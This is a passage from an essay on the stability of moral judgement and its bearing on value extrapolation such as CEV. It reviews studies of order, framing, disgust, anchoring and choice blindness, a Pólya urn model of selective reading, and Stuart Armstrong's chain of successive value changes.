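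The two cases do not influence each other equally. People who start with Push tend to condemn it, and then judge Switch almost as harshly. People who start with Switch tend to accept it but still condemn Push. So neither the first case nor the last always has more influence, unlike in the simple models of the weight *w* and of Giovanni's three beliefs. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, proposed that order affects only judgements of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when an action they find unacceptable comes immediately before.

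The direction of the effect can be hard to guess for other pairs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also compared harming someone with failing to help them. Presenting the harmful act first lowered the share of philosophers who rated the two alike from 29% to 17% in one pair, but raised it from 25% to 38% in another. Responses to cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody, shifted less, by 4 to 8 percentage points across all participants.

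In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Switch got an average badness rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (*d* = 0.62), which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. Participants rated Drop and Push as more acceptable when they came after Switch, by half a point for Drop (*d* = 0.31) and about a third of a point for Push (*d* = 0.18). These shifts are smaller, but they suggest that the rule Wiegmann and colleagues proposed is too strict.

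*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in legal judgement. In five experiments, lay participants responded to scenarios about killing and suicide, some of which drew on the English case of *Dudley and Stephens*, in which shipwrecked sailors killed a cabin boy for food. Participants responded to some scenarios the same way whether they saw them first or second, but their responses to others changed with the order.

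Troop and Lagnado tested whether the order effect arises because people want to be consistent or because one scenario draws attention to a feature of the other, but neither explanation clearly fitted the results. A reviewer suggested that a sympathetic killing makes a cruel one seem more outrageous by contrast. Troop and Lagnado replied that this might only restate the effect unless someone could explain why the contrast has that result. Strong emotion may not be necessary for order effects, since Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, report them in dilemmas that involve losing objects rather than lives.

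### Whether order changes people's principles

A changed principle could matter more for extrapolation than a changed rating of one imaginary case, because the person would go on to apply the principle to other cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for such a change at the end of both studies by asking about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect of achieving it. The doctrine can justify treating Push as worse than Switch, because the man's body stops the boxcar in Push, whereas the death in Switch does nothing to save the five.

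In the first study, the order of the cases seemed to influence philosophers' views of the doctrine itself. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. The gap was larger when Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered the order of two pairs of cases together, one about the trolley and one about moral luck. When both pairs were in the order that encouraged different ratings, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

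Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgements of them, and that these philosophers then chose a principle that justified those judgements. Non-philosophers did not show the same pattern for this doctrine. He suspects that many of them did not connect the abstract question with the earlier cases. If so, skill in philosophy may help the effect of an incidental factor spread from one judgement to the principles behind many others.

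The second study did not reproduce this result, although order again had a large effect on how people rated the cases.

| What participants did | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers who rated Switch and Push equally | 54% | 73% |
| 2015: all participants who rated Switch and Push equally | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all participants who rated Switch and Drop equally | 46% | 70% |
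| 2012: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2015: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 12 points in the new direction to 6 points in the original one, which excludes the 16-point effect of 2012. But unlike in 2012, participants in 2015 answered questions about epidemics and nuclear accidents between the trolley cases and the principles, and half of them were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the first result was a fluke. It is reasonable to believe that order changes judgements of cases, but it remains unclear whether it changes principles.

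### Whether expertise or reflection helps

The 2015 study tested in several ways whether training makes people immune to order effects, and did not find that it does. If it did, an extrapolation procedure could start by training people. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that specialists are less affected by order.

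Wording affected philosophers too. In one question, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read about a disaster with the same structure, described by how many people would die. On the first such question, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about people dying, compared with 43% and 83% of other academics.

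Some of this might be reasonable if, as the psychologist David Mandel has suggested, participants read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same words should then have had the same effect when the question came second. Instead, people who had already answered a question with the opposite wording split more evenly between the options.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of each case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others, with median times of 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 on the second. Of this group, 39% rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection therefore changed people's conclusions, but it did not measurably reduce the influence of order. The study was probably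 large enough to detect even a fairly small reduction.

A minute and a half is very little time for reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect order effects to vanish at some level of expertise. They doubt, for example, that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would change her view depending on the order of the cases.

The philosopher Regina Rini finds the first study's results puzzling because experts should be able to remember what they think. If someone asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but ignore distant poverty, it would be odd for him to work out the answer from scratch. Rini suggests that the philosophers whose answers shifted may have had no settled view, and may know this about themselves. Partly in response to her criticism, the second study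 included a question about whether participants' views were stable, and people who said they were stable were just as susceptible. Rini, in her exchange with Schwitzgebel (2015), doubts that such a question identifies the people with stable views, because few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable.

### When an order effect is learning

Not every effect of order is a mistake. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish "updating effects" from "genuine ordering effects". An updating effect appears while a person is still going through the cases, and might occur because they have learned something. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may realise that saving more lives doesn't justify everything, and then judge Switch more harshly. A genuine ordering effect is a difference that remains when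 people judge the cases only after seeing all of them.

Horne and Livengood argue that updating effects are common but are not in themselves a reason to distrust a judgement. They think the evidence for genuine ordering effects in philosophical judgement is weak. They also point out that perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning are sensitive to order, so rejecting every judgement with a genuine ordering effect would mean rejecting nearly everything we believe. Schwitzgebel agrees that the mere existence of an effect proves little, but he thinks its size matters. He and Cushman found shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points in every type of case they tried. He also doubts that professional philosophers learned much about the trolley problem in the minutes between two versions of it.

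The distinction weakens the evidence that order changes people's final views. Participants rated the first trolley case before they had seen the second, and did not go back to it. If they had gone back, those who started with Switch might have revised their answer after Push, and both groups might have reached the same view. The question about double effect came after all the cases, so it passes Horne and Livengood's test, as Schwitzgebel notes, but it is also the question on which the two studies' results differ.

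Even a rational update can make the result of extrapolation depend on the order of cases. If people learn a lesson from Push only when it comes first, two copies of the same person who see the cases in different orders can reach different conclusions. Order becomes harmless only if both copies eventually learn the same things and apply them to their earlier decisions.

### How many judgements stay the same

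A framing effect can be real and still leave most judgements unchanged. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) estimates how many judgements change by comparing the share of people who make a judgement under two "frames", which may differ in wording or order. One example is Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron's experiment about a man who lies to sell a faulty car. When the version with a stranger as the buyer came first, 88% of participants thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger, compared with 66% when the version with a friend came first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's judgement and a 78% chance that the person would have judged the same way in either order.

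Across 30 statistically significant effects, Demaree-Cotton found that about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same under a different framing, with individual results ranging from 60% to 96%. She left out comparisons that showed no significant effect, and including them would have raised the average. She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. He gave a 45% chance of error as an example of a risk that is too high. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% reliability is good enough for a belief one would give up if a strong objection appeared.

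She also has reason to expect judgements about other cases to be more stable, because trolley cases are strange and difficult, and few people have a personal stake in them. Research on other kinds of judgement suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, such as those about abortion. She concedes that nobody has run the experiments needed to confirm this for everyday moral questions. If she is right, Fred's dislike of a solar system full of paperclips should be more stable than his opinion of the trolley problem.

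The 80% figure is probably too high for the cases it covers, because it comes from comparing different groups of people. This comparison shows only the net change, which is the minimum share of people whose judgement depended on the wording. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action under either wording. Demaree-Cotton's method would count no judgements as dependent on the wording, even though changing it might have turned 20% of people against the action and another 20% in favour of it, so that 40% changed their judgement.

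In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar objection to relying on group comparisons alone. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions. But some people change their answer even when the question is identical, so a researcher has to subtract those changes before attributing the rest to framing.

The published studies may also exaggerate framing effects, since researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, on describing outcomes positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect on moral judgements in studies that compared groups was *d* = 0.50. A correction for publication bias reduced it to a modest 0.22. With an effect of that size, about 59% of one group would score above the other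 group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Small effects can also add up. If five independent frames each had an 80% chance of leaving a judgement unchanged, all five would leave it unchanged only about a third of the time. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but says nobody had studied how several frames interact. Some could cancel each other out. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) disagree with the philosopher Joshua May, arguing that framing effects would cause trouble even if they changed only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. That seems right for a long chain of reasoning, where one altered judgement can affect later ones.

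The way a researcher asks for a judgement can also change it. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants. Changing the task, or whether people considered two actions separately or together, could reverse which action they judged morally better. An extrapolator would face the same problem even with a perfect copy of the person after reflection, because it would still have to choose how to question the copy.

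### Comedy, bad smells and clean hands

The evidence on mood is weaker than the evidence on order. In a widely cited experiment, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people either a five-minute comedy clip from *Saturday Night Live* or part of a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked them about the trolley problem. The odds of approving of pushing a man off a footbridge were nearly four times as high after the comedy as after the documentary, although most people in both groups still rejected it. Answers about diverting the trolley with a switch did not differ significantly between the groups. Valdesolo and DeSteno proposed that the thought of pushing someone normally provokes a bad feeling, which the good mood counteracted.

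Only a small minority of the 79 participants approved of pushing the man, so the result depends on few people. Nina Strohminger and colleagues followed it up in 2011 with recordings that produced either amusement or "elevation", the warm feeling people get from witnessing great kindness. Amusement made participants more permissive about breaking moral rules, while elevation made them less so. This gives some support to the effect of comedy, but not to the idea that good moods in general make people more permissive.

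Disgust has received far more attention. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged various acts more severely when they sat near a bad smell or at a filthy desk, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film. In three of the four experiments, the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily sensations. In another paper that year, Schnall and other colleagues reported that cleanliness made judgements milder. One experiment used a word puzzle to prompt thoughts of cleanliness, and in the other, people washed their hands after watching a disgusting film.

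David Johnson and colleagues repeated both cleanliness experiments in 2014, with the original materials and much larger samples. The word puzzle had an effect of *d* = −0.60 (negative values mean milder judgements) among 40 people in the original experiment and −0.01 among 208 in the replication. Handwashing had an effect of −0.85 among 43 people in the original and 0.01 among 126 in the replication.

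Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) gathered every study they could find, published or not, in which researchers induced disgust before or during a moral judgement. Across 50 studies, disgust made judgements slightly more severe, with an average effect of *d* = 0.11. They found signs of publication bias, and one correction for it lowered the estimate to −0.01. They considered even 0.11 an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced an effect. Schnall and her co-authors objected that an average over everyone does not test their prediction that disgust mainly affects people who pay attention to their bodies.

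In Landy and Goodwin's analysis, disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest effect, so a real effect would be easiest to find there. Kendall Eskine and colleagues (2011) had reported that people who drank something bitter made harsher judgements, in a sample of 57. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment in 11 studies with a total of 1,137 people. The combined effects were smaller than the original, and none was distinguishable from zero.

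Experiments with philosophers are no more conclusive. Kevin Tobia and colleagues found in 2013 that the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, influenced philosophers about as much as other people, but in the opposite direction. A real influence could work this way, but noise alone also often produces results that change direction from one group to another.

None of these mood effects is established well enough to rely on. The most plausible is the effect of comedy on the footbridge case, but it still needs to be replicated in a large study. A general effect of disgust, if there is one, is probably at most about a sixth as large as the effect of order on Switch. Thoughts of cleanliness and handwashing had no detectable effect in the larger studies.

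These results concern mild feelings that researchers can produce in minutes. They provide little evidence about grief, depression or terror, any of which might last through a long period of reflection. But they undermine the idea that a bad smell on the first morning would noticeably change most people's moral judgements, let alone their final values.

### Asking the same question again

A person may answer the same question differently on different occasions, even with no new influence. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, on three occasions six to eight days apart. Some participants accepted a judgement on one occasion but not on another.

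*How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the study, reports that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were not noticeably less stable than answers in other tests of moral judgement. This counts against the explanation that people change their answers because these dilemmas are unusually hard. The post also reports no evidence for the two other explanations the researchers examined. Some of the changes might be measurement error, such as participants misreading a question or pressing the wrong key.

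Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had earlier compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found all three about equally stable on three measures. When people did change their answers, he could not easily explain it as them changing their minds for a reason. This matters because a change made for a good reason would be an improvement, like Fred's change of mind about the boxes.

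Kidney allocation is a more realistic example, since hospitals have to decide which patient gets an organ. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though some were much less stable than others. People changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it. The researchers were concerned with AI tools that learn moral preferences from surveys, because these surveys usually ask each person a question only once.

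Very different kinds of instability can produce the same average rate of change. Suppose people answer a set of two-option questions twice, and 15% of their answers change. Everyone might have a clear leaning on every question and give their usual answer about 92% of the time. Or people might be completely settled on 70% of the questions and choose at random on the other 30%.

An extrapolator would need to know which pattern applied. If the person had clear leanings, asking each question several times would reveal their usual answer, and the variation would resemble measurement error. If they chose at random on some questions, asking again would only confirm that they had no settled preference on those, so Yudkowsky's spread would be high there and low everywhere else. Boerstler and colleagues found a link between instability and difficulty, which suggests that at least some of the variation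 is concentrated in hard questions.

### From a few minutes to long reflection

The order and framing experiments took minutes, and the studies that repeated their questions took weeks. The participants were ordinary people and academics, who did not have full information and years to think. The results therefore measure how large the disturbances are, but not what would happen to them during long reflection.

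In a contraction, accumulated error is at most δ/(1 − *k*), where δ is the size of each disturbance and *k* is the largest share of a difference that survives each step. The experiments give a rough idea of δ but not of *k*. Order moved the average rating of Switch by one point on a scale six points wide, or about 0.17 of its width. If reflection halved differences at each step, a disturbance of that size could recur at every step in the same direction and still leave the person no more than 0.33 of the scale's width from the fixed point. If reflection shrank differences by only a tenth, the limit would be 1.67 times the scale's width, so it would rule out no rating. If reflection magnified differences, there would be no such limit, and even the tiny effects in the disgust studies might matter.

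To estimate *k*, researchers would have to give people the same cases in different orders, let them keep thinking and arguing, and check whether their views came closer together. Horne and Livengood doubt that one experiment has a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He expects order to push the same philosopher one way on one occasion and another way on the next. These effects would partly cancel out, unless the philosopher based other views on one of them before the next occurred.

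Some changes do last for at least a few hours. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) asked people how far they agreed that one should do whatever saves the most lives. Their agreement fell when they considered a case in which a surgeon kills one patient to give organs to five others, and it was still lower six hours later.

Idealised people would also know about these experiments, which might help them correct for order. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested warning philosophers about order effects. Schwitzgebel thought a warning would plausibly weaken the effects, but that it might also strengthen them by making people more anxious to be consistent with their first answer. He added that even if the warning made their answers stable, they might have stabilised in the wrong way.

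## How a small difference can grow

A passing influence can change a person's final values only if its effect persists, spreads to other judgements or grows. Several ordinary habits could make this happen. People try to agree with what they said before, and someone anxious to be consistent may keep defending a first answer long after the influence behind it has gone. People also choose what to read next, try to change who they are and learn from one another.

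### Staying consistent with an earlier answer

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

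Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose someone might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. A price of $25 lies inside both ranges, so her first answer could be yes or no. If she happens to say she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, she will also say the better one is worth more than $25. Her later answers are orderly, so an observer who saw only those would think she had definite prices in mind from the start. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

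The price a person names for wine is partly a guess about the market, so most of their other experiments used a loud, unpleasant noise played over headphones. Participants heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one experiment, people who had first considered being paid 50 cents to hear the noise again later asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The two groups' prices had not converged after nine rounds of pricing and listening.

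The order in which people heard noises also affected the payment they wanted for listening. In another experiment, participants set prices for noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who started with the shortest noise asked for $5.56 on average for the 300-second one, while those who started with the longest asked for $3.65. Both groups asked for fairly similar sums for the first noise, then adjusted up for a longer noise or down for a shorter one.

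In a further experiment, everyone considered the same three suggested prices, 10, 50 and 90 cents, each with a different noise. People who saw the prices in rising order asked for 45 cents to hear the last noise, although they had just considered 90. Those who saw them in falling order asked for 63 cents, although they had just considered 10. The first price still had more influence than the latest one, contrary to the simple model in which the last argument counts most.

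The suggested price made no detectable difference when participants ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. It also didn't detectably change how many people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice. Someone's price for a noise may therefore be arbitrary even when they know quite well how much they dislike it compared with other things. Arbitrary questions can also influence answers that don't involve money. In a final experiment, an arbitrary first question roughly doubled the number of seconds of noise people would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade.

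*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reported that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. If so, an arbitrary influence could affect whether someone likes or dislikes an experience, as well as how strongly.

Consistency keeps the original difference from shrinking and spreads it to related judgements, but doesn't by itself make it larger. A person who puts an arbitrary weight on animal suffering in one decision could then use the same weight consistently when balancing it against jobs, taste and tradition. Every later decision would depend on that arbitrary weight, and checking those decisions for inconsistency would not reveal that it was arbitrary.

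### Weaker replications

The keyboard result has not replicated well at its original size. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to reproduce it with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using similar products and random numbers. The original study asked people the most they would pay for each item and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 between the random number and the price. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked 78 students the same question, the correlations were all close to zero. When they asked 79 students the lowest price at which they would sell each item, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. They also found no effect on the prices people put on lotteries.

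Their experiments took place in a laboratory instead of a classroom and used some different products. They accept that these changes might explain the weaker result, but if so, the effect is fragile. Fabio Tufano and co-authors also found a more modest effect when they revisited the original study, according to a summary by the Nottingham School of Economics. They argue that such disappointments are to be expected when researchers treat statistical significance as the only test of a surprising result.

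Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of this kind, which found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. Random numbers had less influence than non-random ones. A much larger meta-analysis covers anchoring in general, including factual estimates, where a suggested number might pull people's guesses towards it. The preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, puts the average effect at a large *d* = 0.82. But the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or when people have an incentive to answer well. By contrast, incentives made no discernible difference in the 53 studies of prices.

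An openly random number is the clearest example of an incidental factor, but it is also the kind of anchor with the weakest evidence. Random numbers probably move people's valuations a little sometimes, but they probably don't routinely triple them. The replication by Fudenberg and colleagues mainly tests whether an arbitrary number affects the first answer. It provides less evidence about whether people then stay consistent with that answer, which matters most for extrapolation because some other influence could supply the starting point.

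### Defending an answer one never gave

If people value consistency with their earlier answers, a false belief about what those answers were might change what they think. Researchers at Lund University have tested this with "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) connects this research with coherent arbitrariness.

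Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed text in which two statements had the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

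Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, counting those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had chosen the end of the scale, they missed about a third of them.

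Some of the answers may not have reflected a real opinion to begin with, although Hall and colleagues resist this explanation because the statements concerned prominent public issues and the participants' ratings were often far from neutral. The study could not show whether the new views would have lasted, because the researchers explained the trick at the end of the session.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before doing so. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants rated political proposals on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm what the screen showed, and the others also had to explain it. Everyone could correct an answer with a button, and they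 corrected about half of the altered ones.

Participants rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, this time on paper, and once more after about a week. The table gives the share of these later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

| Original answers | Minutes later (experiments 1 and 2) | A week later (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
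| Altered, and accepted by the participant | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, but corrected by the participant | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of the trick, because people were less confident about the answers they failed to correct, and those answers might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, since the altered answers were picked at random. By that measure, the trick moved ratings by about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. One false report about a person's own opinion still produced a real change, but between two fifths and two thirds of it had gone in a week, and nobody measured what remained after a month. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya,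 Gupta and colleagues, 2014), people came to prefer the face they had wrongly been told they chose. According to Strandberg and colleagues, that shift had disappeared a week later.

Explaining an altered answer seemed to strengthen its effect. Among people who accepted an altered answer, ratings a few minutes later had moved about 20 points if they had only confirmed the answer and about 30 if they had argued for it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people persuade themselves with their own arguments. This is plausible, but people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, so the ones they accepted may have been those they cared about least. Across all altered answers, the difference between the two groups was too small to rule out chance. Among people who accepted altered answers, those who talked longer did not change their ratings measurably more.

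If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for extrapolation, because asking someone to think of reasons for their view is an obvious way to help them reflect, but it could also entrench a view they hold by accident. Idealisation might still help people notice when their answers have been altered. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking caught more of the altered answers, and a person with a perfect memory of their own ratings would presumably catch all of them. But a perfect memory would not help someone whose original answer was accidental.

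### Choosing what to read next

A passing influence could also have a lasting effect by changing what the person learns. Someone who reads a moving article about factory farming on Monday may look for another on Tuesday. A Pólya urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Here a red ball stands for an argument in favour of some value, a blue ball for an argument against it, and a draw for the reader's choice of what to read next.

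The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After two reds, it is 3/4. The share of red balls always settles because each new ball makes up a smaller part of the total. Before the first draw, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

After a red first draw, the probability density at each long-run share *s* becomes 2*s*, so high shares are more likely than low ones. The chance that red ends up in the majority is the area under this line above one half:

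1 − (1/2)² = 3/4

The side that wins the first coin flip therefore has a 75% chance of dominating the person's reading in the long run. After three reds in a row at the start, red's chance is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

A person who has already read widely is more stable. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the colour drawn first ends up in the majority only 59% of the time, and each colour's long-run share will probably be between about 30% and 70%. This gives some reason to expect settled adults to be less sensitive than children to small differences, and people to be most sensitive on questions that are new to them. Unfortunately, extrapolation would introduce many new questions.

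The order of draws does not by itself affect the urn's final contents. If two people each draw six red balls and four blue, in any order, their urns end up identical. People diverge because an early draw makes them likely to read different things later. Shuffling a fixed reading list would therefore not test for this problem, because fixing the list prevents early draws from changing what people read.

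All of this assumes that the reader's chance of choosing a congenial argument exactly equals the share of such arguments among those they have read so far. If the reader's taste for agreement is stronger, the result is more extreme. For example, if the chance of choosing red is proportional to the square of the number of red balls, the person eventually reads only one side.

When the preference is weaker, the effect of the early accident fades. Suppose the reader follows the urn half the time and otherwise flips a fair coin to decide which side to read. The share of red then tends towards one half, whatever the first draws were. This can be very slow if the reader rarely flips the coin. If they flip it only one time in ten, the total amount read must grow about a thousandfold to halve the average imbalance left by an early draw. If they flip it half the time, the total must grow only about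 fourfold.

The model also assumes that the supply of arguments never runs out, and that each one makes the reader more inclined towards the side it supports. But someone who read everything would have read the arguments on both sides, and a bad argument for a view can make the next one for it less appealing. People also do not always avoid disagreement. William Hart and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies and found that people had only a moderate preference for information that supported their existing views (*d* = 0.36). The preference reversed when opposing information was useful for a current goal. If an idealised reader wants to find out the truth, the best argument against their view is useful in this way.

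### Choosing who to become

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Someone who becomes more like that person may then have different wishes about who to be. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to CEV in a post on LessWrong because he saw no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition. He imagined a sequence of selves, each of whom chooses the values of the next:

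1. Armstrong 1, the present one, wants to be more altruistic and to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, and extends his concern to everything alive.
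5. Armstrong 5 sees that the boundary of life is unclear as well, since there are things like viruses. He decides to value whatever is worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to somebody, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 cannot bear that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

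Armstrong does not think this sequence is inevitable. He says it could also end, for example, in complete indifference or in negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. He also denies that the last self's values have any authority just because they grew out of his own. Torture could probably make him accept any values, he says, and those would have grown out of his present ones too. An objector might answer that, unlike torture, this path is one Armstrong would have wanted to follow. Armstrong replies that, now he knows where it leads, he wants to change it, and that he would want his initial values to win any large conflict.

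The chain works because each self approves of the next one but not necessarily of later ones. Armstrong 1 approves of Armstrong 2, who approves of Armstrong 3, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by Armstrong 7. In the simple model where a value has a weight between 0 and 1, suppose each self fully approves of any successor whose weight differs from its own by at most 0.2. The weight can then go from 0 to 1 in five approved steps.

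A small difference at the start could send such a chain in another direction. If Armstrong 1 had just received help from an old friend, he might have wished to be more loyal instead of more altruistic. Armstrong 2 would then have been unusually loyal and might have seen no reason to extend his concern to strangers, let alone to rocks. This is one source of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

Many commenters on Armstrong's post replied that particular steps contain mistakes. One wrote that altruism means concern for others, but most of the chain changes who counts as "others", which needs its own reason. If the reason for concern is that creatures feel pleasure and pain, it covers people and higher animals but not viruses or rocks. Another pointed out that an unclear boundary doesn't make everything on both sides of it equal. Sentience could come in degrees, and Armstrong 4 could try to work out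 how much weight to give each creature. A third noticed that Armstrong 5's decision to value all worthwhile things is circular, because it amounts to valuing whatever is valuable.

That commenter added that CEV is supposed to make people think better at each stage. Armstrong 1 would probably not make such a mistake, so Armstrong 5 should be even less likely to make it. On this view, Armstrong has described a bad extrapolation, and a good one would have stopped or changed direction at an earlier stage.

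It is harder to decide where the chain goes wrong. One commenter imagined asking an AI to rule out chains like this. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't smart enough to answer and asks to be made a little smarter, so the AI asks for a rule that identifies safe upgrades. Other commenters disagreed about which step was the first bad one. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to protect any particular value. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

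The present self's horror at the result isn't good proof of an error either. One commenter compared Armstrong to a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the reasoning leads, but that is no reason to refuse. Another commenter compared Armstrong to a child dismayed to learn that adults care more about work and less about play.

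These replies seriously weaken this particular chain, but they don't remove the general problem. A wiser self can detect circular reasoning whatever its values, so greater intelligence should protect people from the mistakes Armstrong 4 and 5 make. But becoming more altruistic or more loyal doesn't have to involve a mistake. If neither change involves a factual or logical error, a more intelligent Armstrong 2 has nothing to correct, and he will judge the choice by the values it gave him. The commenters' defence is therefore strongest if most large changes of value rest on errors, but nobody in the discussion shows that they do.

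### Influence between people

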